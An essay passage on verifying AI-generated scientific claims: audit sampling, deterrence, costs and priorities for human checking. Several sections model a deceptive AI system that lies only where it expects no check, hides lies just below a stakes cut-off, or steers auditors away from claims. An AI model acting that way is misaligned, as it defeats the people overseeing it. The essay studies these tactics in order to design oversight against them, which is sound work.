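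Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Their agreement let METR state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers are still in the position of Hardwig's layman, with good reasons to trust METR but without access to its evidence.

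The access did reveal a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But METR had seen a private version of the company's report and other internal data, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This difference of judgement does not prove that the report was dishonest, but people checking an agreement from the public version alone could not have found it.

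METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data. This was probably the only practical way for such a small team to cover so much material. A human-operable base that worked this way would depend on the company under examination for both the records and the tool for reading them, so people would need to recalculate a sample of the results without AI.

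Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should want to see the full report and follow a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. An agreement with an AI system could settle access beforehand by giving at least two human teams the right to see all the raw evidence, even if the public sees only their conclusions. The system might object that some of its records would be dangerous if humans had them, and the teams could not test that claim without reading the records.

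## How large must the base be, and what would it cost?

Even with full access to an AI system's evidence, people could check only some of its claims. They might rely on an audit sample, a random selection of claims that they check in full. The sample size depends on how rare the false claims are, and hardly at all on how many claims the system makes.

### What a random sample can detect

If a fraction *f* of claims is false, a claim drawn at random is true with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* random claims are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is

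1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Claims checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A small base can therefore detect widespread error but will probably miss one decisive lie. If a system makes a million claims and only one is a lie, a sample of 300 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

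The same 300 checks work about equally well for ten thousand claims or ten million, so the sample needn't grow as AI systems produce more. But the harm from the falsehoods it misses does grow, since a 1 percent error rate means 100 falsehoods in ten thousand claims and 100,000 in ten million.

The table assumes that people finish every check and that a check always exposes a false claim. If a check exposes only 70 percent of false claims, the chance of finding one with *f* at 1 percent drops from 95 to 88 percent, and people need about 430 checks to restore it. Unfinished checks are a bigger problem. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50. At that rate, people would have to start about 1,160 checks to finish 300. None of the original papers described an experiment fully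 enough for another team to design a repeat without asking questions. A deceptive system could also make its false claims hard to test, so people should count a claim as unsupported if the system fails to supply what a test needs.

True claims sometimes fail a test too, because of chance or a small difference in method. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, researchers retested findings from 164 papers and got the original result for 49.3 percent of them. But IFP, a US think tank, estimates in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) that roughly 11 percent of papers are truly unreliable.

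Suppose that 3 of 300 sampled claims are false and that a tenth of the true ones fail by accident. About 33 claims will fail, and 30 of those failures will be false alarms. If people repeat every failed test, and the accidents are independent, about six claims will fail twice. A third round will leave the three false claims and probably nothing else. The whole procedure takes about 339 tests, only 39 more than testing each claim once, so removing false alarms adds little work as long as people repeat failed tests before declaring a claim false.

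### What would deter a lie?

Sampling can also discourage lies that it would never have caught. Suppose a lie gains the system *G* if people miss it and costs the system *L* if they catch it, which they do with probability *p*. On average the lie is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so it stops paying once

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

People must catch more than 90 percent of lies if the gain from lying is nine times the loss from being caught, but only a little over 10 percent if the loss is nine times the gain. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that economists have long studied this trade-off in tax inspection and law enforcement to find the best mix of detection and punishment.

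When people check 2 percent of claims, the loss from being caught must be more than 49 times the gain from going undetected to deter a single lie. A scheme that needs many lies is easier to deter, because the chance of catching at least one of *k* lies is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which passes 50 percent at 35 lies and 90 percent at 114.

Harsher penalties can backfire by making checkers less careful, an effect that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". Suppose a check costs $75,000 and catching a lie is worth $7.5 million to whoever pays for the check. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one claim in 100 is a lie. If lies become rarer than that, checkers cut back, and lying becomes worthwhile again. In theory, the rate of lying settles at about 1 percent whatever the penalty, and a harsher penalty only reduces the number of checks. In laboratory experiments,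 people inspect less when punishments are harsher, although offenders respond to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A law that fixed the sampling rate would prevent checkers from cutting back after a run of honest years.

A penalty that could bind a superhuman system is harder to identify, but its developer at least has money to lose. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, proposes that authors pay a refundable deposit with each manuscript and forfeit it if they fabricate results. AI developers could pay similar deposits. But as Bauer points out about liability, a promise to pay is credible only up to the amount someone can collect. If a false claim about a drug would earn $100 million and people had a 2 percent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $4.9 billion to make lying unprofitable on average.

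A system with aims of its own might not care about its developer's money. People could threaten to retrain it, reduce its computing power or switch it off, but this deters lying only if the system wants to avoid those things and expects people to carry out the threat. The threats would also do little to deter a system that its developer will replace next year anyway. The cancer project took an average of 197 weeks from choosing a paper to publishing the replication, and an AI system that had lied at the start would probably have been out of use by the end.

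People must also still be able to impose the penalty, and be willing to. If a successful lie would put the system beyond their control, *L* applies only when they catch the lie in time, and *G* could be larger than any penalty they can threaten. A society that cannot manage without AI is unlikely to switch it off over a false melting point, so being able to carry on without AI makes the threat more believable. If people would switch a system off for any lie, a system that has told one loses nothing more by telling others. Smaller penalties for smaller lies would avoid this, as they do in criminal law.

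### Selective honesty

All of this assumes that every claim had a chance of being tested. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims and people can test only 6,000 of them. If they test 300 of the 6,000 at random and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 60 of the 6,000 are false, but they have learned almost nothing about the other 4,000. If the system lies whenever it knows that nobody can check, up to 40 percent of its claims could be false, and people would still find no errors.

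Testing more of the 6,000 would not help, because an honest system and a selectively honest one would give the same answers on them. In a simulation with AI agents, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found that randomly checking a few claims kept whole reports honest and gave outcomes about as safe as full audits. This is good evidence that small samples can work, but not that claims an auditor cannot check can be trusted, because the simulated auditor could have checked any claim.

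A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty if the system can't tell which claims people are able to test. Suppose it lies in 200 claims that it believes people can't test, but they can in fact test one in 20 of them, or ten. If people test a tenth of all testable claims, they have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one lie. Catching one would also show them that the system lies when it expects no check, which should make them doubt every untested claim it has made.

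People can make it harder for the system to guess what the staff can test. They could keep some sensors secret, and they could store samples and test them years later with methods that did not exist when the system made its claims. Anti-doping authorities keep athletes' samples for up to ten years so that they can retest them with newer methods. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether the base is any good, and publications, job advertisements and equipment orders could still reveal what the staff can test.

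### What similar work costs now

NIST's laboratories are the closest existing model for the measurement part of a base. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts their funding at $843.9 million in fiscal year 2026. The administration requested $729.2 million for 2027, about 14 percent less, but proposed raising spending on NIST's AI testing centre from $11 million to $28 million. The laboratories do much that a base would not need, such as quantum computing research.

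Coordinating measurement between countries is far cheaper. The conference that governs the metric system, CGPM (2022), set the member states' combined contribution to BIPM at about €13.6 million for 2026. National laboratories also lend staff to BIPM, so the full cost is higher.

Repeating an experiment in the cancer project cost about $53,000. For the social sciences, HigherGov, a government grant tracker, lists $6.76 million in US defence research funding for the Center for Open Science's part in SCORE, the programme behind the 164 repeated papers. That is about $41,000 per paper. The true cost could be lower, because the grant also paid for other work, or higher, because some of the 865 researchers who took part probably had other sources of pay.

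IFP estimates that a biomedical replication costs $75,000 in full, compared with $300,000 for a new paper. IFP starts from the cancer project's reported cost per experiment but treats it as a cost per paper. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, so the cost per paper was closer to $115,000.

The cost of training a doctoral scientist varies so much by country and field that any single figure is an assumption. A plausible figure is $500,000, based on five years at $100,000 a year, including supervision and equipment.

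### An illustrative budget

These figures allow a rough budget for a base in a large, rich country. Both the staff numbers and the annual cost of $250,000 per full-time scientist, including overheads, are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement laboratories | A fifth of NIST's laboratory funding | $169 million |
| Audit sample | 300 claims in each of 10 fields, at $75,000 each | $225 million |
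| Checks of high-stakes claims | 200 claims at $500,000 each | $100 million |
| Unaided practice | 2,000 scientists for a fifth of their time | $100 million |
| Training | 100 new scientists at $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Proofs, software and records | 100 full-time staff | $25 million |
| **Total** | | **$669 million** |

The sample covers ten fields separately because a good record in chemistry is little evidence of a good one in medicine. If scientists work for 30 years, about 67 of the 2,000 will retire each year, and training 100 a year allows for others who leave early. The total cost is about four fifths of the funding for NIST's laboratories, or 1.4 percent of the $48 billion budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. IFP thinks the NIH could usefully spend about the same amount on replication alone.

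Most of the assumptions change the total only moderately. Doubling the cost of training adds $50 million, and pricing each sampled check at $115,000 adds $120 million. If the base needed half of NIST's laboratory funding, the total would rise to $922 million.

The cost depends most on how rare a falsehood people want to detect. The budget covers enough checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing when 1 percent of claims in a field are false. Detecting a rate of 0.1 percent would take a sample ten times as large and raise the total to about $2.7 billion. For 0.01 percent, people would need 300,000 checks a year at a total cost of nearly $23 billion, almost half of the NIH's budget, and they would still have little chance of catching an isolated lie.

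Checking every claim would cost even more. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, calculates that if a research programme checks everything it generates, and each claim costs *c* to generate and *t* to check, a budget *B* covers at most *B*/(*c* + *t*) claims. At $3,000 to generate a claim and $75,000 to check it, $225 million would cover about 2,885 claims. Making generation free would raise the number only to 3,000. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that physical testing will stay expensive while the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero, unless governments or companies invest heavily in laboratories.

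Better records are probably the easiest way to save money. Ma observes that an author organises the evidence for a claim once, while everyone who checks it has to reconstruct the argument. The cancer project obtained raw data for only 16 percent of its experiments, even after asking the authors. If AI developers had to supply raw data, samples and full methods with every claim, and this cut the cost of a check to $50,000, the audit sample would cost $150 million. The developers could also pay for the audit through a fee on each claim. At a million claims a year, the fee would be $225 per claim to cover the original $225 million.

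### Would slower science cost lives?

Critics can object that money and talent would save more lives in AI research than in checking. Heidari and Mohseni answer a similar objection to human-led research. They point out that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it. They also argue that a society using things it does not understand loses the ability to foresee and correct the consequences, and that in the extreme, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on.

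In their last reply, they concede that in an emergency researchers could hand a whole investigation to AI and leave understanding it for later. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they have done, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards. People would still decide which questions to ask and what the findings mean for them.

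A base would still take money from new research. The $669 million in the illustrative budget would pay for about 2,230 new papers a year at IFP's price, or 1.7 percent of the 130,000 papers the NIH funds each year. The loss could be greater if AI makes each research dollar more productive. And if laboratory tests limit the pace of research, the base would compete with AI-led projects for instruments and technicians, which cannot be added quickly even with more money.

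The losses are much larger if people have to wait for a check before they can use a result. Suppose an AI system reports a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, and a check takes six months. If the claim is true, 5,000 people die during the wait whom the treatment would have saved. If it is false, using the treatment without the check will kill 100,000 people before anyone notices. Assuming the check is always right, waiting saves lives on average only if the claim has more than about a 5 percent chance of being false.

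For most claims the possible harm is much smaller, and people can use the result while they check it. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that every result must wait for a check, but fairly weak against a base that costs a percent or two of a research budget. It also points to a real danger of such a base, that officials might turn an optional check into a compulsory delay without asking how many people would die because of it.

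### Rival states and shared checks

Competition between states makes waiting harder still. A state that keeps a base but uses new results at once loses little ground to a rival without one. But if it holds back each new AI system for six months of checks, it could fall well behind. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the rival will by then have systems that can handle tasks about three times as long. States would probably keep the laboratories and drop the delay, or hold back only the systems that seem most dangerous.

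A state has selfish reasons to pay for part of a base. The base's staff might find a fault in a weapon or a power grid before an enemy exploited it, and the state could carry on if a foreign company withdrew its AI. The state has less reason to pay for checks of public scientific claims, because every other country benefits from the results for free, so each would prefer that another country paid.

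The usual answer to this problem is to share the cost. Such arrangements can last, as BIPM has under a treaty signed in 1875. If ten countries split the audit sample in the illustrative budget, each would pay $22.5 million for it instead of $225 million, and each country's total would fall to about $467 million. They could also share archives and reference samples. Each would probably keep its own staff to handle military and commercial secrets, and in case a crisis closed borders.

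A shared base would need laboratories in several countries, partly so that one fault could not affect every check. The members would also have to stop one another from steering the sample of claims away from their own companies. They could number the claims, and each member could seal a random number in an envelope before anyone opened theirs. They would then add up the numbers and count that far through the list of claims, returning to the top whenever they reached the end. This would pick a claim at random as long as at least one member had chosen its number at random and kept it secret.

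The treaty behind BIPM doesn't show whether states would accept this for AI. Countries agree about the kilogram because nobody gains much from a false one, whereas a country with a leading AI company might gain a lot from a claim that others couldn't check. The members would need the right to take samples and data from that company, and its government might refuse to grant it.

### What to check first

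Heidari and Mohseni would give priority in explaining AI results to findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, and the same rule makes sense for checking them. A simple way to apply it is to estimate how much harm each dollar of checking would prevent:

*qdH*/*C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that a check would expose a false claim, *H* is the harm a false claim would do before people noticed it if nobody checked, and *C* is the cost of the check.

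Take a claim about a new battery with a 5 percent chance of being false. A $75,000 check would expose the error 80 percent of the time, and the harm would be only $10 million, because buyers would soon notice that the battery didn't work. Each dollar of checking prevents about $5 of harm. Now take a claim that a new organism is safe to release. It has only a 0.1 percent chance of being false, and a $20 million check would expose the error only a tenth of the time. But a mistake would cost $5 trillion and nobody could undo it, so each dollar prevents $25 of harm. (If no check could reveal the error, *d* would be zero, and people would have to decide whether to act without one.)

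IFP uses a similar calculation to compare replication with new research. Repeating a typical biomedical paper is worth only 0.16 times as much as spending the same money on new work. Repeating a paper that is in the top 5 percent for influence and has a one in three chance of being wrong is worth 7.77 times as much. An audit sample consists largely of ordinary claims, so most of it is a poor investment by this standard. The sample is valuable because it helps estimate how often a system is wrong and deters lies, and IFP's calculation leaves out both benefits.

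Finding the doubtful claims takes judgement. According to The New York Times (2026), experts in the SCORE programme correctly predicted about three quarters of the time whether a finding would hold up. The programme also tried to have machines make these predictions, but none of the attempts worked consistently (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Experts may be worse at judging claims from an AI system that reasons in unfamiliar ways.

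Newer AI systems could still help by pointing to specific mistakes, which people can often confirm more easily than find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method in which AI proposes possible errors and tests each one repeatedly, so that experts have fewer false alarms to read. The method found errors that researchers confirmed in their own published papers. But an AI system that chooses what people examine can also steer them away from some claims. People should therefore draw part of their sample at random from the claims that the AI passed.

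Ranking claims by stakes has a similar weakness, because a system that knows the rule can put its lies in claims just below the cut-off. Random checks across all claims, including dull ones, make those lies more likely to be caught. The developer should have no say in the ranking. IFP criticises an NIH scheme that relies on researchers to propose their own work for replication, since they have little reason to nominate their most influential findings and even less to nominate their shakiest.
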